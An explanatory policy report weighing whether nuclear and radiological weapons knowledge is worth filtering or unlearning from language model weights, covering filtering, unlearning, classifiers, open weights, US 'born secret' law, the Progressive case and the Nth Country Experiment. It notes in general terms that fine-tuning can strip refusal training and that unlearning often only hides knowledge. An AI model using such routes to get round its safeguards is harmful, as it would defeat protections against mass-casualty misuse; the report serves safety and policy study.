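# Whether nuclear and radiological weapons knowledge is worth removing from AI model weights

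## What it means to remove knowledge from a model, and which weapons are at issue

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. In the process, it learns much of what the text contains, including some information relevant to weapons. AI companies and governments usually group the weapons that could cause mass casualties as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A developer that does not want its model to help with such weapons can train the model to refuse, screen its conversations, or try to make sure that it lacks the knowledge. Much of the experimental work on the last approach concerns biology. Nuclear weapons and radiological devices differ from biological weapons and from each other. The key design data for nuclear weapons are secret and the materials are scarce, whereas the science behind radiological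 devices is public and the materials are easier to get.

### How knowledge gets into the weights, and two ways of taking it out

A trained model consists mainly of numbers, its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained research models with 6.9 billion of them, which is small by commercial standards. The weights start out random, and so does the model's output. Training then runs through the training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns (about 550 billion tokens in this case, a token being a word or a piece of one). At each step the model predicts the next token, the training program compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and it shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the right token more probable. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, training tries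 to make the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

as small as it can, and each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A model learns facts by being trained to predict text. If thousands of training documents mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that produces "Canberra" in the right places predicts those documents better, so training shifts the weights towards values that produce it. The fact is stored across many weights, which also help store other facts. This is the basic reason why removing knowledge from a finished model is harder than deleting a file.

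Pretraining data filtering avoids the difficulty by taking documents on a hazardous subject out of the corpus before pretraining begins. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial on CBRN text at the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual procedure. A classifier scores each document for harmfulness, and the developer drops every document above some threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more of the dangerous text but also more harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked on biology, added a first pass that takes little computation, checking each document against a list of key terms. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the corpus, and only the rest went to the classifier.

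Filtering training data cannot remove knowledge from models that already exist, and it limits only what a new model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it.

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer gives out, certain knowledge. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the idea began with privacy: people had a "right to be forgotten", and companies wanted to remove the influence of someone's data from a model without the expense of retraining it. Most methods use a "forget" set of texts and a "retain" set. The simplest runs training backwards on the forget set, replacing the model's weights $\theta$ with $\theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$, so that the model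 gets worse at predicting those texts. This is usually combined with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage to other knowledge. Other methods first look for the parts of the network that seem to carry the knowledge and alter only those. A third approach, circuit breaking, trains the network so that its internal activity stays the same when it reads harmless text but shifts in an unrelated direction when it reads harmful text.

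Unlearning may not delete the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts the results into three levels. At the lowest, where the survey places most gradient-based methods, the model only stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker but still present. At the highest, true forgetting, even someone with full access to the weights could not recover the knowledge, and the survey treats this as an open problem. An earlier review, *SoK* (2025), also concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. "Removal" is a convenient name for both filtering and unlearning, since both aim to produce a model without the knowledge, but it is not strictly accurate for unlearning methods that only hide it.

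### Refusals, classifiers and open weights

In refusal training, the developer takes a pretrained model and trains it further on sample exchanges in which it declines dangerous requests. This teaches the model to refuse, but it isn't meant to remove the model's existing knowledge, which remains. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a 2023 passage by Jain and colleagues, which says that such further training, or fine-tuning, rarely alters the underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If that is right, a user who gets past the wrapper can still use all of those capabilities.

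A conversation classifier is a separate model that reads the exchanges between users and a deployed model and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. It leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged. Anthropic built one for nuclear subjects with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and compares it to an email spam filter. Like a spam filter, which protects only the mail that passes through it, a classifier works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers and users reach it from outside.

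That condition fails for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, run them on private hardware and alter them. Users do not have to keep the developer's classifier. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it can be trained away, and O'Brien and colleagues report that others have undone existing protections of this type within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The developer also cannot recall the copies. If the knowledge was never in the weights, whoever wants it there has to find it and add it. This is why much of the interest in filtering comes from people who work on open models.

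### What a model adds

Removing knowledge is useful only if the knowledge would have helped somebody. The usual measure of that help is uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other public tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amazon, names web search, the open literature and community forums as the comparison. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives little uplift, even if the output looks alarming, because the textbook is already available. Public information can still provide uplift if the model saves a novice time, finds mistakes in a plan, or replaces some tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and never fully write down.

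Uplift also limits what removal can achieve. Deleting all knowledge of a subject from a model removes only the help that the model would have given, and published sources on the subject remain available.

### Three kinds of device

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. A nuclear explosive is a device in which this chain reaction grows fast enough to cause an explosion. Nuclear explosives include both states' weapons and improvised nuclear devices, which a group might assemble from stolen or diverted material. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that the US Congress requested, discusses improvised devices at length. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts them as nuclear explosive devices in its nuclear security glossary.

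Very few materials can sustain such a reaction. In the strict sense used in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, fissile isotopes are those that neutrons of any energy can split, including slow ones. In discussions of weapons, "fissile material" generally means highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Both are man-made, and the National Academies judge that only a state could acquire the industrial facilities needed to make them. Inspectors account for these materials in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

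The other two devices involve no chain reaction, so neither needs fissile material. They expose people to the radiation that radioactive atoms give off as they decay, which happens in any quantity of material. The IAEA's security glossary defines a radiological dispersal device as one that spreads radioactive material "using conventional explosives or other means". If it uses explosives, it is commonly called a dirty bomb. A radiation exposure device does not spread material but exposes members of the public to radiation, normally without their noticing. Hospitals, industry and researchers use other radioactive materials every day, and the National Academies describe these as more available than fissile material and often less secure.

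A nuclear explosion would do far more harm than a radiological device. The National Academies estimate that a crude nuclear device in a large city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people and wound hundreds of thousands more. In its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb, and expects that in most dirty bombs the conventional explosive would hurt people more than the radiation. A dirty bomb would mainly contaminate property, frighten people and require an expensive clean-up, so the NRC calls it a "weapon of mass disruption". The National Academies are a little less reassuring. They describe several city blocks closed to the public during a long clean-up, and do not rule out some deaths. According to the CDC's *Radiological Exposure Device (RED)*, the effects of an exposure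 device range from none at all to radiation burns, cancer or death, depending on the material, the time a person spends near it and the part of the body exposed. The National Academies add that such a device could go undetected for some time.

Nuclear weapons are catastrophic and very hard to obtain, while radiological weapons are easier to obtain and far less deadly. A single verdict on "nuclear and radiological knowledge" would obscure this difference, and there is already some evidence that test results differ between the two. Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write attack plans with and without a model, had specialists grade the plans, and confirmed material uplift in the radiological domain only. That result covers written plans for scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. According to the NRC, radiation from most dirty bombs would cause far fewer.

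### The case against removal

Someone who thinks that developers should not bother to remove nuclear and radiological knowledge can appeal to five premises.

1. The secrets are not in the corpus. In the United States the information that a weapon designer would most want is Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons and on the production of their materials, and a model cannot learn from text that it never sees.
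2. Nobody can separate the public part from ordinary physics. The same principles serve reactors and weapons, so a filter that takes out enough to matter will also take out what students, engineers and doctors need. Chen and colleagues themselves call it an open question how precisely a developer can target such dual-use material.
3. Material, not knowledge, is the barrier. A person who has read everything and has no fissile material has no bomb.
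4. Removed knowledge comes back. Further training restores it, or the user supplies it in the prompt.
5. Other safeguards do the job. Refusal training and conversation classifiers already stop the dangerous exchanges, and they do so without making the model ignorant.

The argument against removal does not need all five premises. Any one of three would be enough if it were completely true. If the secrets are absent, there is nothing secret to remove. If material is the only barrier, a better-informed builder is no closer to a weapon. If classifiers catch everything, removal only repeats their work. The premise about ordinary physics is different because it concerns the drawbacks of removal, not whether there is a danger. The claim that knowledge comes back covers two different cases: a model that learned something and had it suppressed, and a model that never learned it. Few people would deny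 that there is some truth in each premise. Most of the disagreement is about how much, and the case against removal depends on the answer.

Whether removal is worthwhile also depends on the weapon, because each premise can hold for one and fail for the other. Secrecy law covers the design of nuclear weapons, but no comparable law covers the science of radiological devices. A filter might also remove harmless knowledge, which is reactor physics in the nuclear case and more often radiation protection and medicine in the radiological case. Removed knowledge is easiest to restore where there is plenty of public text about it. A classifier can catch only what its makers know to look for, and governments hold part of that knowledge for nuclear weapons. The two weapons seem to differ most on the premise about material, but that difference supports arguments both for and against removal. The National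 Academies find the technical barriers to a radiological device much lower than those to a nuclear one. Because the material is easier to get, knowledge could become what holds an attacker back, but the device is also simpler, so there is less knowledge to withhold.

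## How much classified weapon design data a model could have learned

Officials have released nuclear secrets by mistake, and outsiders have worked some out. American law also treats as secret some information that the government never owned. These cases are exceptions to the argument from secrecy, the first premise in the case against removal, which assumes that governments keep weapon designs off the public web. The remaining questions are how much of this secret material a model is likely to have learned, and whether a developer could find and remove it.

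### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official judges that its release would damage national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, and anything that fits the definition is secret until officials release it. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing "special nuclear material" (roughly, fissile material), and using that material to generate energy. Under the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the government must declassify such information once it determines that publication would not put the country's defence and security at undue risk.

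Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, describes its strongest form, in which the origin of the information makes no difference, so a weapon design is secret even if a student works it out alone.

Officials read the definition more narrowly than its literal wording, which would make a good part of any reactor engineering course secret. Under the regulations that implement the Act, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), they start by presuming that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of critical steps in making nuclear material are Restricted Data. They presume that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are open, along with most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced.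 Before classifying something new, they must consider whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would make the whole system less credible. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must not classify it.

The same regulations contain a procedure that fits awkwardly with the doctrine. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person generated without a government contract. One of them must do it in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. On the doctrine, the student's design is secret at once. On the department's procedure, it seems to become Restricted Data when one of two people signs a document. This difference matters a good deal when the "private person" is a company with a language model. (In *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) the Department of Energy published a rule under which these regulations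 would lapse after five years unless it renewed them. The definition in the Act would remain.)

The definition gives little support to Zhang and Henderson's passing suggestion that the Act may also cover radiological information. The definition covers nuclear explosives and the materials that can fuel them, whereas most of the science relevant to a dirty bomb is ordinary radiation physics, which officials presume to be unclassified.

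### A magazine article on the hydrogen bomb

The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article called "The H-Bomb Secret" for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly. According to Zhang and Henderson, he used material in the public domain but combined it in a way that revealed an idea few people knew. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that government officials met the magazine's editors on 2 March and told them the article contained Restricted Data. The editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he found it incredible that a writer with so little background could have uncovered such a secret so easily. The officials offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, and the government sued when the magazine refused.

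The government argued that the article was dangerous because it set out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", so it did not need to claim that every part was secret. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stopped publication while the case went on. A contemporary newspaper report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, described this as the first time an American court had in effect censored the press. Warren reasoned, in a passage reproduced in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, that a wrong ruling against the government might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation", after which the right to publish would no longer matter.

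The injunction did not keep the idea secret. Other publications printed their own accounts during the appeal, and in September the government dropped the suit. *At Last*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from that month, links the decision to another publication having printed the same information two weeks earlier. It also says the government had admitted that the information was available in public libraries, scientific journals and an encyclopedia. The editorial sided with the magazine, but the sequence of events is not in dispute. In The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the editors complained that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on the law. The government did avoid one, which left the constitutional question open.

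Morland read widely and put scattered pieces together, much as people now fear language models could. His case also shows that at least one idea the government regarded as Restricted Data has been in print since 1979, and a large web corpus very probably contains retellings of it. Zhang and Henderson write that Morland's article explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas the 1979 newspaper report said that it described how one works. The newspaper's description is safer to rely on, since an engineer who knows the principle still has most of the work of designing a bomb to do.

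Zhang and Henderson's other example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who drew up a bomb design from public information in 1976. They say the government classified his work. They cite this as evidence that it is easy to design a weapon on paper, but nobody built this one, so the quality of the design is uncertain. The Nth Country Experiment, an earlier government exercise, is better evidence on that point.

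### What officials released by mistake

Federal agencies have also released nuclear secrets by mistake, in some of the many old records they declassified under an executive order in the second half of the 1990s. Congress then required the Department of Energy to report these releases. In its first report, the department found that agencies had wrongly opened four series of files, and one collection of four more, before October 1998. The department had audited about 52 million pages by February 2000, according to a letter from the Secretary to the Senate (Department of Energy, 2000).

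In the seventh report, the Department of Energy had examined about two million more pages in the National Archives and found 94 that held nuclear secrets, or about one in 21,000. The twelfth report lists 574 such pages among about 1.28 million, or one in 2,200. For the *Nineteenth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2005), Aftergood's *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (2006) gives 115 pages out of more than 150,000, or about one in 1,300. The rates probably depend on which boxes the reviewers opened, so they are not good evidence of a trend or of the rate across the archives as a whole.

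Of those 115 pages, 16 held Restricted Data and 99 held Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Formerly Restricted Data is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, and the Energy and Defense Departments have moved it into a separate category. Aftergood notes that the most common kind of mistaken release concerned places where the United States had once stored nuclear weapons, although some information related to design also got out. The government has since withdrawn all of the material from public access.

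According to Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002), the State and Defense Departments mistakenly declassified one group of documents between 1995 and 1998, and improper markings may have contributed. The documents dated from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s.

These releases are the best-documented exception to the argument from secrecy, but a modest one. Most of the pages were not about weapon design, and a language model could have learned from a page in an archive box only if somebody copied it and put it online. A visitor may have done that before the government withdrew the pages, and withdrawal would not have affected the copy, but nobody has shown that this happened with design material.

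### What a web corpus probably contains

The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), a bulletin for staff with access to secrets, says they are likely to come across classified information in the open literature, especially on the web. It allows them to cite well-known open publications that contain classified information, if most of the publication is harmless and the citation does not point to the secret part. The department would have little reason for such a rule if no such publications existed, so by its own account, public text contains some classified information. However, the bulletin covers every kind of classified information, including kinds unrelated to weapon design, and it gives no figures.

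No one seems to have published a count of the Restricted Data in any web corpus, and it is hard to see who could. Recognising the material reliably takes a clearance, and people who hold one must not confirm any they recognise.

Suppose that someone had put all 574 pages from the twelfth report online, and that each page came to about 500 tokens. The pages would total 287,000 tokens, or about one token in 1.9 million in a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size that O'Brien and colleagues used. Models do sometimes reproduce rare passages, but text that recurs in many documents influences the weights much more than text that occurs once. A model is therefore most likely to have learned the leaked secrets that many people have copied and discussed. These provide the least uplift, because anyone can look them up.

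Public writing about nuclear weapons also mixes facts with errors and guesses, and officials with access to the facts may not correct it. A model trained on this writing learns the errors too. A user who asks for a secret may get a fluent answer that they can check only by doing the physics or an experiment, and someone who can do that needs the model less.

It is harder to put a limit on what a model could work out than on what it has read. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes a possible future model that discloses true classified information after inferring it from a large number of documents, but leaves open how likely this is. Classification officials already worry about people making such inferences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they can classify a document made up entirely of public facts if the combination reveals something secret or the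 collection adds enough value. Inference is the weakest point in the argument from secrecy, because a model can give away a secret that was missing from its training corpus. It is an equally serious problem for removal, because if a model can reconstruct a secret from open facts, taking out the few documents that state the secret will not prevent it. The developer would have to remove some of the open facts too.

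Secret archives are a less likely source of weapon design data in a commercial model. The NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has set up a dedicated cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the US military plans to train models on such data, but in accredited data centres and with the government keeping ownership of the data. The resulting weights would need their own protection, but the plan is not evidence that public models contain classified material.

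### Why a filter for secrets is hard to build

A developer that wants to remove all the Restricted Data and nothing else needs someone to pick examples of it for the filter.

Recognising Restricted Data takes training and access. Officials work from classification guides, which list item by item what is secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, even an unclassified guide may go only to people who need to know its contents. Developers cannot rely on markings either, because, as the Department of Energy tells its staff, neither the presence nor the absence of a marking reliably shows whether a document is still secret. A company can employ people with clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports OpenAI's statement that its researchers with security clearances would review uses of its models in nuclear security work.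 Such people might recognise a secret in a corpus, but they could not simply share their findings with colleagues who lack clearances.

The department's bulletin shows why. Its staff may collect open publications on nuclear weapons in general, but they must not restrict a collection to publications that contain classified information, or annotate an open document to show that it contains a secret. Any annotated copy must be reviewed and protected as the secret requires. A leaked fact is hard to pick out among thousands of claims of unknown quality, but a list of genuine secrets compiled by someone with access would show readers where to look and what to believe. The examples for a secrets filter, or the "forget" texts for unlearning, would be such a list.

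The government could keep the list and give the developer only the finished filter. This would help, but a filter precise enough to tell a secret from something close to it would reveal something about the secret each time it did. The filter would probably need protection too, which is awkward when it has to process billions of web pages on a company's computers.

A successful filter would also leave a gap in the model's knowledge, which might reveal what was removed. The department warns its staff that a selective "no comment" can confirm a secret, and that cleaning a computer after someone accidentally encounters a classified document may draw attention to that document. A model that answered every neighbouring question but failed on one might have a similar effect. One failure among thousands proves very little, because language models fail for many reasons. The gap would be more revealing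 if the filter were very precise and outsiders could compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the full corpus.

The bulletin also suggests that staff consider answering questions about a sensitive subject by saying that they do not comment on that type of information at all. A developer could similarly filter by subject, removing detailed text on weapon design whether it is secret or open, true or false. This would require no clearance, and an outsider could infer from the resulting gap only that the developer considered weapon design dangerous. The filter would also catch most leaked design documents. However, it would remove legitimate public material too, and a broader subject would mean removing more of it.

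Government help can assist developers a little in identifying what to remove. NNSA gave Anthropic a shareable list of risk indicators for classifying conversations, but these are warning signs, not the secrets a developer would need to delete. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has objected that good test results may only mean that a model never had the sensitive data.

### Whether a model's output or weights could be Restricted Data

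If a person's private notes can be born secret, then perhaps information produced by an AI model can be too. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it put the instructions together from public sources. If the public can retrieve the information from an open-weight model, they argue that the weights, or the part of them responsible, may be born secret from the moment training encoded it. For a closed model whose developer can block the answers, they suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

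This distinction makes practical sense, but its legal basis is less clear. Whether information is Restricted Data depends on its subject, however securely it is stored. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If weights can contain a secret, that wording seems to cover closed weights as well as open ones. The developer's controls matter more to whether the developer has *communicated* the secret, which is what the criminal law punishes.

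Under *42 U.S.C. § 2274*, the penalty for communicating Restricted Data depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life, whether or not they held the data lawfully. Someone who merely has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. A company that publishes a model for general use presumably has no such intent. But Zhang and Henderson argue that Judge Warren seemed to take "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm. They add that developers have publicly warned of nuclear and other CBRN risks. If they are right, investigating the danger and reporting it would have the perverse effect of creating evidence against the company. Warren's ruling was preliminary, however,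 and does not bind other courts.

The government could also act without prosecuting anyone. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Attorney General can seek an injunction against someone about to violate the Act, and that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use a subpoena to examine a suspected model. An injunction would be of little use once an open-weight model has been released.

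Whether "born secret" applies to information in a model's weights may depend on where the model got it. Unauthorised release does not declassify a government document, so information that the weights reproduce from a leaked one fairly clearly remains classified. If the model derived the same fact from open physics, the information looks privately generated, and under the department's regulations it becomes Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides so in writing. There seems to be no public record of such a decision about a language model. Outsiders, and even the developer, may be unable to tell whether a model reproduced a fact or derived it.

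Another provision requires any person or company that has material that may contain Restricted Data, and intends to release it, to have the Energy Department review it first. Taken literally, this would require developers with reason to suspect that their weights contain such data to submit them before publication, which would have large consequences for open models. There is little sign that the department reads the rule this way. Zhang and Henderson call on the government to set clear thresholds and a process for smaller developers, which suggests that they know of none.

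Any attempt at enforcement would face constitutional objections. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they regard restrictions on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it happens, which American courts seldom allow. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes the 1979 injunction as one of the few in the country's history that stopped publication of a story, and the government abandoned that case before an appeals court could rule.

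As of October 2026, the Energy Department appears to have taken no public position on whether model weights can be Restricted Data. The closest it has come is *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy for its own work. In it, the department warns staff that AI tools may produce controlled information and requires them to treat such output like any other spill of controlled data. But "controlled" covers much more than nuclear secrets, and the policy does not bind AI companies.

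The US government used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw models. TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* reports that in June 2026 the government imposed an export control on the company's two most powerful models, with very little explanation. The article does not connect the order with Restricted Data. Export law is also difficult to apply to models. Just Security points out that today's models can probably generate controlled technical information, but the rules were written for discrete transfers, such as sending a file, and a deployed model can generate new answers for anyone with access.

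Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. Morland and Phillips did their work without a language model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. That would weaken the case for removing secrets, but it would not by itself show that removing open knowledge is pointless, since public information can also provide uplift.

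## What published physics teaches, and what it leaves out

Governments have deliberately published far more nuclear science than they have released by mistake. A language model's knowledge of nuclear weapons probably comes mostly from this open literature and from later writing based on it. Whether removing that knowledge from the model would help depends on how far a person can get toward building a weapon by reading, and on what the model adds for someone who could also use a library.

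### What governments published, and why

The Smyth Report, the first official account of the atomic bomb, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report outlined the development of the secret laboratories and production sites and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. Princeton University Press published it as a book that September, and it became an instant bestseller (Graham, *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, 2025). It had sold more than 125,000 copies by 1973, according to the bookseller Powell's.

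The historian Alex Wellerstein, on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2017), traces the idea to letters of March 1944 between Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research. The public reason, which Smyth gave in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the book edition's title), was that citizens could carry out their responsibility for national policy wisely only if they knew the facts. Smyth did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else.

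Publishing the report also served secrecy, because it showed people how much they could disclose. In the foreword, quoted on the website Rocky Flats Facts, Groves saw no reason to keep the project's administrative history or its basic science from the public, but he warned of severe penalties for going further. Wellerstein, in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), paraphrases the message as saying that the information is important for a democracy, but anyone who goes an inch beyond it will go to jail. Smyth later recalled that he had meant to call the report "Atomic Bombs", but secrecy kept those words off the first printing, which carried only the long, dull subtitle.

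Civil uses of nuclear energy then added much more to the open literature. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries co-operate on peaceful nuclear technology, and in 1955 scientists from many countries met in Geneva to exchange papers on it. Engineers need published physics to run a power industry, and doctors who treat patients with radioactive isotopes need published figures on dose and shielding. These needs remain, so a developer that removes the material from a model gives up some of the benefits of publishing it.

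### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified technology alone, according to declassified papers quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. China had not yet exploded its first bomb, and American officials worried that an unnamed "Nth country" might get one next.

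Much of what outsiders know about the experiment comes from records collected and published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University. The laboratory started with two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966, so the team never had more than three members. They could use the laboratory's computers and read anything unclassified, but nothing classified. They could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's facial expression might give something away. They still needed security clearances, because under the "born secret" doctrine any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data from the start.

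The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took nearly three, and Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because it was the more appealing problem, and they acknowledged that they could have turned in a design for the simpler type much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who wrote a critique of the design, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about appealing problems. Three years is therefore probably longer than such a team would have needed for a first design.

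The design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, with no actual explosion. By Dobson's account, the experienced Livermore designer James Frank told the two men afterwards that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable. However, the Nuclear Museum reports that some experts did not share the team's confidence. It points to Eby and Germain's critique, but government reviewers have redacted so much of it that outsiders cannot tell how serious the objections were.

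Even if the design was sound, the experiment covered only a small part of making a weapon. The team had no fissile material, made no parts and caused no explosion. It assumed that its imaginary country would have the laboratories and factories it needed. One appendix estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and then roughly $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. By the project's own figures, making the plutonium would cost more than the design work, which a few young physicists did on paper.

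They were also unusual young physicists. The laboratory selected its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three could have done it, Frank suggested not. They also knew from the outset that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not. The report describes "possible security leaks" that the team came across at the laboratory and in print, so they may not have been fully separated from secret information.

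A large web corpus probably contains some of the same physics, along with much that scientists have published since. A model trained on it can't necessarily do what Dobson and Selden did. They started with the literature, then spent years deciding what mattered in it, doing calculations and discarding mistakes. But the experiment weakens the argument from secrecy. If physicists could reach a credible first design from open sources in the 1960s, the absence of classified documents from a corpus gives only limited protection. The experiment also poses a problem for supporters of removal, since the physicists worked from public sources without a model.

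According to an earlier page from the National Security Archive, when the Energy Department released part of the report in 1995, it cut the bibliography, even though every work in it was unclassified. Reviewers presumably thought a list of the public sources that had helped was dangerous in itself. A training corpus may contain many of those works, but they are mixed in with millions of others and nothing marks them as useful. A model that could reliably pick them out for a user would be supplying the list the reviewers removed.

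### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

Frank doubted that written information was enough. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find the understanding behind them much harder to transfer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use this kind of observation to argue more generally that designing a weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If designers stopped work and died without training successors, that knowledge would die with them. Physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again. In that qualified sense, they argue, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

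*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the two Edinburgh researchers' evidence for newspaper readers. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected producing the material to be hard and turning it into a bomb to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller against joining the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

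MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the 1990s these laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs up to a million lines long, but the designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. At most a few dozen people in the United States counted as fully experienced designers. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapon designer.

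The most important objection to this argument for removal comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves, who concede that nothing in their research rules out a crude device built fairly quickly by taking short cuts. They think South Africa's programme did this to some extent. A group that wanted a single crude explosion would need much less than the ten-year apprenticeship, which produces people who can refine a modern arsenal.

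The Nth Country Experiment is also evidence against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's view. Dobson and Selden had no experienced designer to teach them, and if Livermore's verdict was right, they acquired enough judgement for a credible design within three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that the experiment did not test the practical skills needed to build a bomb. They could add that Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would work only when Frank, who had the relevant experience, told them. The two men had already concluded that it was credible without a test, so they may not have needed him, but a group working alone would have had to rely on its own judgement.

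The designers' own testimony is also hard to weigh. People who design weapons for a living may be inclined to believe that nobody could replace them by reading. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, accepts that the significance of tacit knowledge is open to dispute, and that the positions people take tend to follow their social interests. The designers may still be right, but what happened in actual programmes is more useful evidence than what they said about their own skill.

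Skills can also become less tacit over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, so a laboratory now only needs to train its staff to use them. Some of the skills that weapon programmes struggled to develop in the 1940s may also have become less tacit, which would make the early history a poor guide to the present.

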